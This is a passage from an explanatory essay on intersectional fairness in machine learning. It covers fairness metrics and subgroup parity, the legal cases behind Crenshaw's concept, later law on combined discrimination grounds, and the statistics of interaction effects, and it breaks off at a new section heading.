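# Multi-attribute fairness and intersectionality in machine learning: how groups are defined and measured

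## Fairness by attribute, by subgroup, and the idea of intersectionality

Researchers in machine learning fairness study whether models trained on past data treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to correct those that do. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan or an interview, or how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Most tests compare a model's results for men and women, or for Black and white people, but a model can treat Black women in a way that neither comparison reveals. Researchers often call this problem intersectionality. They took the word from Black feminist thought and legal theory, where it more broadly means the study of how systems of power such as racism and sexism interlock, and how the identities they produce shape one another.

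### How a group fairness check works

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses X for what a decision-maker can observe about a person, such as income and credit history, and Y for what the decision-maker wants to know, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Since Y lies in the future, the classifier predicts it from X, and Ŷ denotes the prediction. A bank might accept all applicants with Ŷ = 1 and reject all those with Ŷ = 0.

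A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on the basis of which unequal treatment is illegal or considered wrong. The attributes protected by law vary by jurisdiction. For employment in the United States, *Who is protected from employment discrimination?*, from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine characteristics, including gender reassignment, and marriage and civil partnership. According to *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023), the European Union's private anti-discrimination law has a closed list of six: racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age, and sexual orientation. None of these lists includes social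 class, although writers on intersectionality regularly study it alongside race and gender.

In a dataset, a protected attribute is a column, A, with a value for each person. Deleting the column does not make a classifier fair, because many ordinary features carry a little information about the attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. Each such feature predicts gender only weakly, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they can predict it well. An auditor therefore needs the column to compare the groups.

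Group fairness is the requirement that some statistic of a model's results be about equal across groups. Under statistical parity, that statistic is the rate of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b.

In words, a member of group a has the same chance of acceptance as a member of group b. The formula leaves out whether the decisions were any good. A company that picks carefully among the applicants of one group and carelessly among those of another, at the same rate, satisfies it perfectly, and the people it picked carelessly will probably do worse in the job. Error-rate parity brings in the true outcome:

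P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1, this compares true positive rates: among people who would repay, the share who get the loan. With y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share who get the loan among people who would not repay. If the recorded outcomes Y reflect past injustice, equal error rates measured against them do little good. The word "positive" also causes confusion, because in crime prediction the "positive" class is the undesirable one, and a false positive is someone the model wrongly predicts will commit a crime.

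Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual routine, in which a practitioner picks a metric, computes it on a test set (cases kept out of training) and compares the result with a fixed threshold. A common threshold is the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US federal regulations, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. A bank that accepts 50% of men and 38% of women fails this test because the ratio of the two rates is 0.76.

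Roy and colleagues found that the vast majority of methods assess fairness on a single attribute. The simplest way to extend these methods to several attributes is to check each one separately, for example by comparing men with women and then Black people with white people. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls this kind of check marginal fairness, after the row and column totals in the margins of a table. Gohar and Cheng (2023) use the term "independent" groups for the same idea in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*.

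### Four hundred applicants

A classifier can pass fairness checks on each attribute separately and still reject everyone in a subgroup. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example stated in proportions. To put it in whole numbers, suppose 400 people apply for a loan: 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. The classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

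| Accepted | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

A lender can accept men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, while giving no loans to Black women or white men. The ratio of acceptance rates is then exactly 1 for both gender and race, the best possible score under the four-fifths rule.

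This happens because a marginal rate is an average of cell rates. Half the women are Black and half are white, so the rate for women is ½ × 0% + ½ × 100% = 50%. Suppose the classifier accepts a share t of the Black women. For the overall rate for women to be 50%, it must accept a share 1 − t of the white women. For the overall rate for Black applicants to be 50%, it must also accept 1 − t of the Black men, and therefore t of the white men. Every value of t from 0 to 1 passes both checks. A classifier that accepts all four subgroups at the same rate has t = ½ and the one in the table has t = 0, but their marginal rates are identical.

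Switching to error rates does not help. Suppose that in each cell 50 people would repay and 50 would not. Of the 100 men who would repay, the classifier accepts the 50 who are Black, a true positive rate of 50%. The rate is the same for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, and the false positive rates come out at 50% too. Inside the cells, all of these rates are 0% or 100%. (Kearns and colleagues call equality of false positive rates "equal opportunity". Roy and colleagues use that name for equality of true positive rates, so the term needs care.)

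Kearns and colleagues named the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wins a larger share of seats than of votes. They also report similar violations in standard models trained on real data.

Perfect cancellation is presumably rare. Dilution hides harms more often, as in an example that Roy and colleagues take from law, a ban on headscarves at work. If 5 in every 100 women who apply for a job wear a headscarf, and the employer rejects them and accepts everyone else, the acceptance rate is 95% for women and 100% for men, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. A check on religion would probably show a larger gap, but only between Muslims and others, and would not show that Muslim men are unaffected.

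### Checking every combination

An intersectional subgroup consists of people who share a combination of attribute values, such as Black women. Subgroup parity requires the chosen statistic to be about equal across all such subgroups. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, gives the example of a loan model. Two genders, two races and two citizenship statuses (US and non-US) make eight subgroups, and statistical parity requires all eight to have roughly the same chance of a loan.

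Subgroup parity is the stronger requirement. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that it guarantees parity on each single attribute, by the law of total probability. If Black women and white women both have an acceptance rate of 50%, then so do women as a whole, whatever the proportions of the two groups. The same holds for approximate parity, since an average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged. Parity on each single attribute does not guarantee subgroup parity, as the table of 400 applicants shows.

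The extra protection requires more data, because n yes-or-no attributes produce 2ⁿ subgroups. If the nine characteristics in the Equality Act were all yes-or-no, they would produce 512 subgroups, too many for the 400 applicants to fill even with one person in each. Estimates are also less reliable for small subgroups. For a group with a true acceptance rate of 50%, the typical sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 and about 16 points in a sample of 10. Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds therefore raise false alarms in small intersectional groups and miss real disparities in large ones. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats the difficulty of verifying fairness with such scarce data as the main practical problem that intersectionality raises for the field.

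The variable A can take one value for each combination of attributes, such as "Black woman" or "white woman", and both definitions apply as before. *Classification* makes this point but warns that this approach "does not address the important concept of intersectionality", which concerns the particular forms of disadvantage that people who belong to several protected groups may experience.

### Intersectionality as a theory of power

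Black women and white men both have an acceptance rate of zero in the table of 400 applicants. A subgroup parity check counts these as equal violations. A writer in the intersectional tradition has good reason to distinguish them, because racism and sexism affect Black women's lives well beyond the bank, and white men face neither.

The intersectional tradition starts from systems of oppression. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists, stated that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking". The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the word intersectionality in 1989, in work on how anti-discrimination law failed Black women. In *Intersectionality’s Definitional Dilemmas*, the sociologist Collins (2015) found general agreement that race, class, gender and similar categories work as "reciprocally constructing phenomena" that shape social inequalities,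 but wrote that definitions of what counts as intersectionality remained far from clear.

Collins and Bilge, in *Intersectionality Revisited*, the closing chapter of their book on the subject, distinguish racism and sexism, which are unjust systems, from race and gender, which are categories of identity. Writing about the categories in place of the systems drops the reference to injustice. In their account, the categories get their meaning from the systems, and the systems shape one another, so there is no "pure" racism separate from the rest. They examine power in institutions and laws, in culture and the media, in everyday rewards and punishments, and in dealings between individuals. They also hold that intersectionality combines inquiry with practical action for social justice, so measurement alone is not intersectionality in their sense.

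The bank could repair its classifier by accepting 50 people from each cell, which would achieve subgroup parity exactly. But the table would still contain only people who applied, so it would leave out those who had given up on banks. It also would not show who wrote the lending criteria, or the effects of redlining, the refusal of American lenders to serve Black neighbourhoods. Those effects may persist in the credit histories from which the classifier learned.

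Marginal fairness, subgroup parity and intersectionality are separate, but fairness papers often treat the last two as the same. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) introduces intersectionality as Crenshaw's term for discrimination aimed at the intersection of several attributes, then describes her work as about interacting forms of oppression. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that most approached intersectionality as subgroup fairness. They want researchers to go beyond subgroup fairness but do not reject it outright.

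The theory of power behind intersectionality can also supply a reason to prefer statistical parity to error-rate parity. Many fairness definitions accept differences between groups in measured "merit" or "risk" as legitimate grounds for unequal results. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) replies that racism, poverty and similar forces often produce those differences. It argues that if people's potential is about the same in every group, a fair system should usually aim at equal outcomes, and it defines a measure that compares outcome probabilities for every pair of attribute combinations. This measure still only compares subgroups, and Kong objects that such measures deal with intersecting attributes but miss intersecting oppressions.

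Moving from marginal fairness to subgroup parity catches harms that single-attribute checks miss. It is harder to say how much of the theory of intersectionality this move captures, and no single kind of evidence can settle that question.

Court cases and founding texts establish what problem the word "intersectionality" first named. Philosophers ask whether race and gender can be separate attributes at all if each partly makes the other what it is. Theorists can prove what a definition guarantees, for example that parity across subgroups implies parity on each attribute separately, but not the reverse. Their proofs take the attributes as given. Measurement researchers ask where the categories came from and whether a small subgroup has enough data to support any conclusion. Experiments on datasets show what happens to a model after it is corrected for several attributes, and audits show how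 large the gaps are in systems that people use. Whether equal rates would be fair to Black women is a moral question that needs moral argument. Reviews of published research show what researchers do once they have adopted the word.

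## Court cases and founding texts: where intersectionality came from

In 1989 Crenshaw gave the name "intersectionality" to a problem she found in three American employment cases. In each, Black women sued an employer under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds. Judges had to decide whose treatment counted as evidence and which other workers the women could represent.

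### The layoffs at General Motors

Five Black women sued General Motors (GM) and the United Automobile Workers union after losing their jobs at a car plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the federal appeals court's ruling, gives the facts, most of which neither side disputed. Until 1 May 1970 GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. The company blamed state laws that limited women's working hours and barred them from working around moving machinery. Some women did work in the cushion room, where they made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. (Crenshaw's account is slightly different: she wrote that GM hired no Black women before 1964.)

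GM then hired 6 Black women for hourly production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, Black women were 155 of about 8,500 employees, or less than 2%. According to population statistics the court noted, they made up nearly 22% of metropolitan St. Louis.

A recession followed. GM's contract with the union required "last hired-first fired" layoffs, and in January 1974 the company cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs reached workers hired after 24 May 1968, who included every Black woman in production. The janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job, while about three in four of the plant's other workers kept theirs. A white woman who had joined the cushion room in 1965 had enough seniority to stay, but GM had employed no Black women there.

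In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to treat Black women as a protected group. They could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", since a combined claim would amount to a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. The judge refused to recognise any combinations partly for fear of creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", which fairness researchers know as the 2ⁿ problem.

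Once the claims were split, the sex claim failed on its merits, partly because GM had hired women before Title VII took effect. The judge therefore saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to carry forward. The women in production had all been white, so white women's jobs counted as evidence against a claim by Black women.

According to the court record, the judge accepted that the women had viable race claims but wanted to merge them with another race discrimination suit against GM. When the judge in that suit refused, the first judge dismissed the claims "without prejudice", which left the women free to bring them again. According to Crenshaw, the women had opposed the merger because theirs was not purely a race claim. A suit on behalf of all Black workers would have depended partly on how GM treated Black men, and could easily have missed a harm that fell only on Black women.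 Popular accounts say instead that the race claim failed because GM employed Black men, and Crenshaw told the story in roughly this way in a 2016 TED talk.

On appeal, the Eighth Circuit said it did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. It upheld part of the decision on other grounds and sent part of the case back. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court had ruled that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even when they prolong the effects of discrimination from before the law took effect. The case is famous for the trial judge's refusal to combine race and sex, but because of the Supreme Court's ruling, the main challenge to the layoffs would probably have failed even if the judge had been willing to count Black women as a group.

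### Whom could a Black woman represent?

Tommie Moore's employer, Hughes Helicopters, made commercial and military helicopters in California. She alleged that it discriminated against Black women when it chose supervisors and filled its best-paid craft jobs, Labor Grades 15 to 20. The Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (1983) reproduces the workforce figures at the core of her case. These are the counts for June 1979:

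| Group | Labor Grades 15–20 | First-level supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 339 (77.9%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| Black men | 35 (8.0%) | 10 (10.9%) |
| White women | 6 (1.4%) | 3 (3.3%) |
| Black women | 0 (0.0%) | 2 (2.2%) |
| All workers, including other groups | 435 | 91 |

By then Black women were 5.95% of the bargaining unit, the jobs one union represented. At that rate they would have held about 26 of the 435 craft jobs and 5 of the 91 supervisory posts. This comparison assumes they were as likely as others in the unit to have the right skills, but the unit ranged from janitors to highly skilled machinists. The trial court found that Moore had not made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require the employer to respond, and the appeals court agreed.

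Moore got further than the women in St. Louis in one respect, because the court let her sue on behalf of Black women as a group, but it would not let her represent white women. The judge doubted that she would represent them adequately, because she had complained to the EEOC of discrimination against her as a Black woman, never simply as a woman. Yet the table suggests that white women had much the same grievance, since they held only 6 of the 435 craft jobs. A suit on behalf of all women would have had larger numbers and perhaps a better chance.

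The court also refused to let Moore represent Black men, because she had indicated in her deposition that she did not think Hughes discriminated against them in choosing supervisors. The judge added that Black men made up a larger share of the Hughes workforce than of the county's labour force. The Ninth Circuit had "some qualms" about this second reason because it prejudged the merits of the case, but upheld the limits on the class.

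Willie Mae Payne's suit against a drug manufacturer in Cleveland, Mississippi, began in 1972 as a race case, with two Black women and one Black man as plaintiffs. The Fifth Circuit's *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.* (1982) recounts how the class shrank from its original scope of all Black employees and applicants. Payne added a claim of sex discrimination, and the man withdrew because of his religious views. At the end of 1974 the trial court removed Black men from the class.

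The court's reason was a conflict of interest between the women and Black men, who stood to lose if the women proved that the company had favoured men. Until 1968, the company had the state employment service send it only men for material handler jobs and only women for assembler jobs. Material handlers earned considerably more, though neither job needed special skills.

This is a better argument than the one in DeGraffenreid, but the Fifth Circuit limited it. It warned that courts should not "lightly reject" a Black woman's claim to represent all Black people and all women. She could represent both groups if, for instance, an employer favoured white men over everyone else. The court also said that courts usually resolve such a conflict by dividing the class into subclasses, each with its own representative, but by then no Black man remained among the plaintiffs to represent one.

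The trial court later found race discrimination at the plant, but the resulting order gave Black men nothing. A dissenting judge in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.* called this "fundamentally unfair". Black women had won, but they could have kept Black men in the case more easily if they had not also claimed sex discrimination.

### Crenshaw's argument

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, read the three cases together. She argues that courts took white women as the model for sex discrimination and Black men as the model for race discrimination. A white woman who sues for sex discrimination does not have to mention her race. Because her race did not contribute to the harm, courts treat her claim as one about women in general. But when Moore called herself a Black woman, the court doubted that she could speak for women.

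The law therefore protected Black women reliably only where their experience matched one of the two models. If they said their treatment was different, they could be left with no recognised claim, like the women in St. Louis, or with a small group and weak statistics, like Moore. If they wanted to sue alongside Black men, as Payne did, they had a reason not to raise sex discrimination.

One judge thought Black women too similar to other groups to need a claim of their own, while others thought them too different to represent anyone else. These positions look contradictory, and a critic could accuse Crenshaw of the same inconsistency for objecting to both. She replies that Black women's experience can be both similar to and different from that of white women and Black men. She compares it to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident may involve cars from any one road or from all of them at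 once. Similarly, a Black woman may suffer sex discrimination much as a white woman does, race discrimination much as a Black man does, or both together. She may also suffer discrimination as a Black woman, which Crenshaw says is not the sum of the other two.

Crenshaw's traffic analogy also applies to proving discrimination in court. Skid marks and injuries do not always show which driver was at fault. Crenshaw argues that requiring a Black woman to first show whether race or sex caused her injury is like calling an ambulance only after identifying the driver responsible.

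In a less famous image from the same article, Crenshaw describes a basement that holds everyone disadvantaged by race, sex, class, sexual preference, age or physical ability. They stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, just below the ceiling. People with none of these disadvantages live above the ceiling. They sometimes open a hatch, but only people who would be upstairs "but for" the ceiling can climb through. In Crenshaw's view, anti-discrimination law works like the hatch, helping people who would be doing well but for one characteristic and leaving the rest of the hierarchy in place.

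After discussing the court cases, Crenshaw described how feminist and antiracist politics also excluded Black women. Feminist writers had attacked the belief that women belong at home, although many Black women had always worked outside it. Antiracist politics often put the concerns of Black men first. She concluded that these exclusions "cannot be solved simply by including Black women within an already established analytical structure", and proposed starting with the needs of the most disadvantaged people and working upwards.

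Part of Crenshaw's argument is about missing subgroups. Counting Black women separately would have answered the claim that women at GM had suffered no past discrimination for the seniority system to continue. An auditor who adds a row for Black women to a table of loan decisions makes the same correction. But a separate count would not have changed the seniority rule, the Supreme Court's protection of it, or the hatch in Crenshaw's basement analogy.

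### Shelters in Los Angeles

Crenshaw's second major article on the subject, *Mapping the Margins* (1991), focuses more on institutions. It examines violence against women of color, drawing partly on visits to shelters for battered women in minority communities in Los Angeles. Many of the women who came to the shelters were poor, unemployed and raising children. Discrimination by employers and landlords made it harder for them to leave a violent man, and a shelter that dealt only with the violence would have left them with nowhere to go next. Crenshaw called this structural intersectionality because the harm came from how several systems combined in one person's life, whether or not anyone intended it.

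One of her examples came from immigration law. Under a 1986 statute aimed at sham marriages, a person who came to the United States to marry a citizen generally had to stay married for two years before applying for permanent residence. Many women stayed with violent husbands for fear of deportation. In 1990 Congress added a waiver for victims of domestic violence, who could support their claims with evidence from police officers, doctors, psychologists or social agencies. The rule did not mention race, but women who spoke little English, or who depended on their husbands for information about their legal status, were the least likely to have such evidence.

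In another example, a shelter turned away a Latina woman in danger from her husband because she could not show that she was proficient in English. If the shelter had recorded ethnicity, language and outcome, a table could have revealed a pattern of such refusals, but it would not have supplied interpreters or shown why the people who planned and funded the service had assumed that its users would speak English.

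Data can also be missing for political reasons. Crenshaw asked the Los Angeles police for domestic violence figures by precinct, which would have given a rough picture by race because the city was so segregated. The police declined, and one reason they gave was that campaigners against domestic violence feared people would use the figures to dismiss it as a minority problem. Crenshaw used the term political intersectionality for such conflicts, in which groups that campaign on a single issue neglect or suppress the interests of people who belong to two such groups. The last part of her scheme, representational intersectionality, covers how popular culture depicts women of color.

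### Interlocking systems

The idea of combined oppressions is older than the word "intersectionality". The Combahee River Collective, whose members had met since 1974, issued its statement twelve years before Crenshaw's first article. Black feminists had been overlooked in civil rights and Black nationalist groups led by men, and in women's groups led by white women. The collective opposed "racial, sexual, heterosexual, and class oppression", a longer list than the two attributes in the GM case, and wrote that the "synthesis of these oppressions creates the conditions of our lives".

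"Synthesis" implies more than a sum of separate oppressions. The members said they found it hard to separate race from class from sex oppression because they usually experienced them at once. Their example was the rape of Black women by white men as a weapon of political repression, which they considered neither solely racial nor solely sexual. They therefore refused to separate from Black men, and wanted to fight racism with them while arguing with them about sexism. They wrote the statement as a political programme, not as a method for comparing groups.

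Collins gave the idea a more general form in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). Her term "matrix of domination" means the overall organisation of power in a society, within which particular oppressions meet. It is not a mathematical grid with races along one side and genders along the other. At the GM plant, it would include the state laws on women's hours and the union contract. Collins also held that few people are purely victims or purely oppressors, as most have some advantages and some penalties. The white women in the cushion room, for example, could not work on most of the assembly line, but they had jobs that no Black woman held.

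In their later book, Collins and Bilge listed six themes that recur in intersectional work. Social inequality is the usual subject, and power produces it. Relationality means studying how groups and systems are connected instead of comparing them as if they were separate. At GM, for example, the same contract that protected a white woman's job led to a Black woman losing hers. Social context means that the same category can work differently in another place or period. Complexity comes from considering all of these themes together. Social justice is the purpose, though Collins and Bilge accept that people differ over how far scholarship must serve it. Researchers have since used these themes as a checklist for scoring papers on fairness. A subgroup parity check measures inequality as a gap between rates and usually covers little else on the list.

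### Quantitative work within the tradition

In *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, the sociologist Leslie McCall (2005) argued that intersectionality and statistics are compatible. She sorted research in the field by how it treats categories such as "woman" and "Black".

Some scholars take an anticategorical approach. They think that social life is too varied and fluid for fixed categories, and that sorting people into them helps create inequality. They deconstruct categories to show how people made them. Given a dataset, they would ask how the race column came to have its values, and would be reluctant to compute anything from it.

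Intracategorical research looks closely at one neglected group, often through interviews, life histories or case studies. Researchers using this approach are suspicious of social categories but still use them to identify the group they study. Much early work on Black women is intracategorical, and Crenshaw's reading of the GM case broadly fits this approach too.

McCall herself takes an intercategorical approach. She provisionally adopts existing categories to measure inequality between groups and how it changes. She wrote that "the subject is multigroup, and the method is systematically comparative". A researcher studying gender and class together must compare women and men within each class, and classes within each gender. Adding race multiplies the groups again, so the work needs large datasets and statistical models with interaction terms, which test whether two attributes together have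 an effect that their separate effects do not predict.

Her research compared wage gaps by gender, race and education across American cities. She found that forms of inequality did not rise and fall together. A local economy with relatively small gaps between classes could have large gaps between men and women. She would have missed this if she had studied one disadvantaged group in depth or averaged over the whole country.

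This part of the tradition is closest to a fairness audit, and an auditor who compares eight subgroups of loan applicants can fairly cite it as a precedent. But McCall used her comparisons to ask how local economies produced different patterns of inequality, while an audit usually only measures the size of the gap. Adopting categories "provisionally" also obliges researchers to revisit them if they turn out to hide something, which is easy to forget when the categories are fixed columns in a dataset.

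McCall later joined Crenshaw and the legal scholar Sumi Cho to try to define what unites the field. In *Toward a Field of Intersectionality Studies* (Cho, Crenshaw and McCall, 2013), they called intersectionality an "analytic sensibility" and argued that work qualifies by how it treats sameness, difference and their relation to power. Using the word is not enough, and a study's method, whether regression or interviews, doesn't settle whether it qualifies. The definition is so broad that two reasonable readers could apply it to the same audit and disagree.

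### How the law now treats combined grounds

American courts have largely abandoned the trial judge's position in DeGraffenreid. The Fifth Circuit rejected it in 1980, in Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association, holding that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. But courts continued to worry about endless combinations of characteristics. In Judge v. Marsh (1986), a federal trial court accepted combined claims but allowed only one characteristic in addition to the main one.

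In Lam v. University of Hawai'i (1994), the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a woman of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct a law school programme. The trial judge had counted the school's interest in an Asian man and a white woman as evidence against her claim. The appeals court ruled that this was a mistake and that courts must consider race and sex in combination when a plaintiff alleges bias based on both together. In 2020 the Tenth Circuit extended the principle to sex and age in a case about women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a Colorado casino. Each ruling binds only the courts below the appeals court that issued it.

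Courts' recognition of such claims has not made them easy to win. *Multiple Disadvantages*, by Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues (2011), analysed a representative sample of federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Plaintiffs who alleged discrimination on more than one ground were half as likely to win as those who alleged one. Weak cases may explain some of that gap, since a plaintiff with little evidence has a reason to list every possible ground. The study also found that non-white women won less often than any other demographic group.

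California's Senate Bill 1137, in force since January 2025, specifies that the state's main civil rights laws cover discrimination on any combination of protected characteristics. Legislators cited the Lam decision and used the word "intersectionality" in the text. Courts could already read the laws this way, but the bill settled the question. It set no statistical test for deciding when people with a particular combination of characteristics have suffered discrimination.

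European Union law at first took a position much like the St. Louis judge's. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted a survivor's pension for his male partner. The pension scheme required couples to marry or form a civil partnership before the member turned 60, but Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60. No gay man of his age could have met the condition. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone.

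The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 moved away from that reasoning, at least for pay. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on a combination of sex and another protected ground, and member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law. But it doesn't place any new duty on employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so a worker can bring a claim about a combination for which her employer has no figures. New York City's audit law for hiring tools, by contrast, requires selection rates by sex and race combined.

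In Britain, section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 would allow claims of direct discrimination based on a combination of two characteristics. Parliament passed it, but no government has brought it into force. The limit of two was a deliberate compromise to limit the burden on employers. The section would cover an employer who rejects Black women, but if an employer rejected only older Black women, a claim could not name all three characteristics.

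Court records and founding texts are good evidence of what Crenshaw and the women of the Combahee River Collective objected to, and of how much of it could not be measured by counting people. They are a poor guide to how common the harm is, because very few cases reach an appeals court and those that do are unusual. They also cannot settle whether race and gender are separate things. The collective's members reported that they could not separate the two in their own lives, but that could be because each partly makes the other what it is, or because two distinct systems were always acting on them at the same time.

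## Philosophical analysis: what it means for identities to constitute each other

Scholars often call race and gender "mutually constituted" when they believe that each partly makes the other what it is. *Not additive, not defined* (2021), a study in *Feminist Theory*, examined how writers on intersectionality use the term. The researchers could search 37 of the 41 women's studies journals on their list, and found 379 articles that mentioned both intersectionality and mutual constitution. For each of the 540 uses of the term, they noted what the writer thought was constituting what, any definition or example, and anything the writer said mutual constitution was not.

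Only 33 of the articles, about 9%, defined mutual constitution. Writers widely agreed that it rules out an additive view, in which a Black woman faces whatever Black people face plus whatever women face, but they agreed on little else. Many treated it as another name for intersectionality, while a few thought the two ideas conflicted, because things that intersect must first exist separately. They also disagreed about what constitutes what. The study counted 138 descriptions of race, class and gender, including categories, systems, struggles and intersections. Claims about mutual constitution differ greatly depending on which description is used. For example, two systems of oppression could shape each other through laws and workplaces even if the categories "Black" and "woman" had fixed meanings.

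The psychologist Stephanie Shields gave one of the more popular definitions, that a category such as gender "takes its meaning as a category in relation to another category". Most writers only asserted that this happens. The study found that historians did better, because they usually wrote about something narrower than race or gender. One of them, Tomomi Kinukawa, studied the artist Maria Sibylla Merian, who went to the Dutch colony of Surinam in 1699 and relied on the knowledge of indigenous and enslaved people for a book on its insects and plants. Kinukawa argued that such books turned knowledge of nature into property that only white people could own, and that owning it became part of what being white meant.

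The study used this example to define social practices as mutually constituted if they "only exist because they enable each other and are accomplished together". This is a demanding standard. Gender as a whole cannot depend on race in this way, since people distinguished men from women long before they used modern racial categories. A particular country's ideal of womanhood might, but a researcher would need historical evidence to show it, because a dataset that lists each person's race and gender contains no information about how either category came to exist.

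Philosophers have proposed more exact readings of the idea, and a table of subgroups can represent some of them much better than others.

### Combinations with distinctive effects

*Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson, 2016) interprets some central claims of intersectionality as causal claims that social scientists could test. One is that belonging to two categories has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Another is that some causes affect only people who belong to a particular combination of categories.

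Statisticians call a joint effect that differs from what the separate effects predict an interaction. Suppose a lender rejects 10% of white men, 20% of white women, 30% of Black men and 50% of Black women. Compared with white men, being a woman adds 10 percentage points and being Black adds 20. Adding both to the rate for white men predicts a rejection rate of 40% for Black women. The real rate is 50%, so the interaction is 10 points. If r stands for the rejection rate of each group, the formula is:

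interaction = r(Black women) − r(Black men) − r(white women) + r(white men) = 50 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 10.

But effects can also multiply. White women's rejection rate is twice that of white men, and Black men's is three times as high. Multiplying predicts a rate of 10% × 2 × 3 = 60% for Black women, so their real rate of 50% is now lower than expected. The same four numbers give a positive interaction if effects add and a negative one if they multiply. If the first three rates stay the same, the result depends on the rate for Black women as follows:

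| Rejection rate for Black women | If effects add (40% expected) | If effects multiply (60% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | Negative |
| 50% | Positive | Negative |
| 60% | Positive | None |
| 70% | Positive | Positive |

The result even depends on whether the researcher counts rejections or acceptances. The lender accepts 90% of white men, 80% of white women, 70% of Black men and 50% of Black women. Multiplying the acceptance rates predicts a rate of about 62% for Black women, so they seem to do worse than expected, whereas with rejections they seemed to do better. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies odds (here, the number of people rejected for each person accepted). It predicts a rejection rate of 49.1% for Black women, close to the actual 50%, so a researcher who used it would find almost no interaction.

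Nor is there usually a way to avoid interaction altogether. The additive and multiplicative predictions for rejection rates agree only if

[r(white women) − r(white men)] × [r(Black men) − r(white men)] = 0,

which means that at least one of the two attributes makes no difference on its own. If gender and race each make a difference, there must be interaction on at least one of the two scales. A paper that reports "an interaction between race and gender" has therefore said little until it names the scale.

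There is a good case for using an additive scale for a lender's customers, because the result is a number of people, here 10 more rejections per 100 Black women than the separate effects would predict. But critics of "additive" thinking objected to the idea that oppression is a collection of separate burdens, and they were rarely choosing between statistical scales. Someone could share their objection and still accept that the effects on rejection rates add up at a particular bank.

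Interaction is also different from unfairness. If the lender rejected 40% of Black women, there would be no interaction on the additive scale, but the lender would still reject them four times as often as white men. A lender that rejected 10% of men and 20% of women, whatever their race, would show no interaction on any scale but would still reject women twice as often as men. In the earlier table of 400 applicants, by contrast, neither gender nor race had an overall effect, and the entire pattern was interaction.

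A table of subgroups contains all the numbers needed to calculate interaction, so it represents this part of intersectionality well. Auditors can do the same calculation with real error rates, and multilevel models can help estimate the interaction when subgroups are small. It is harder to establish whether the interaction is causal. For example, the Black women who applied may have had lower incomes. A statistician might treat income as a rival explanation, but low income could itself result from racism and sexism, and auditors cannot tell from the table which is the case.

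### More than the sum of its parts

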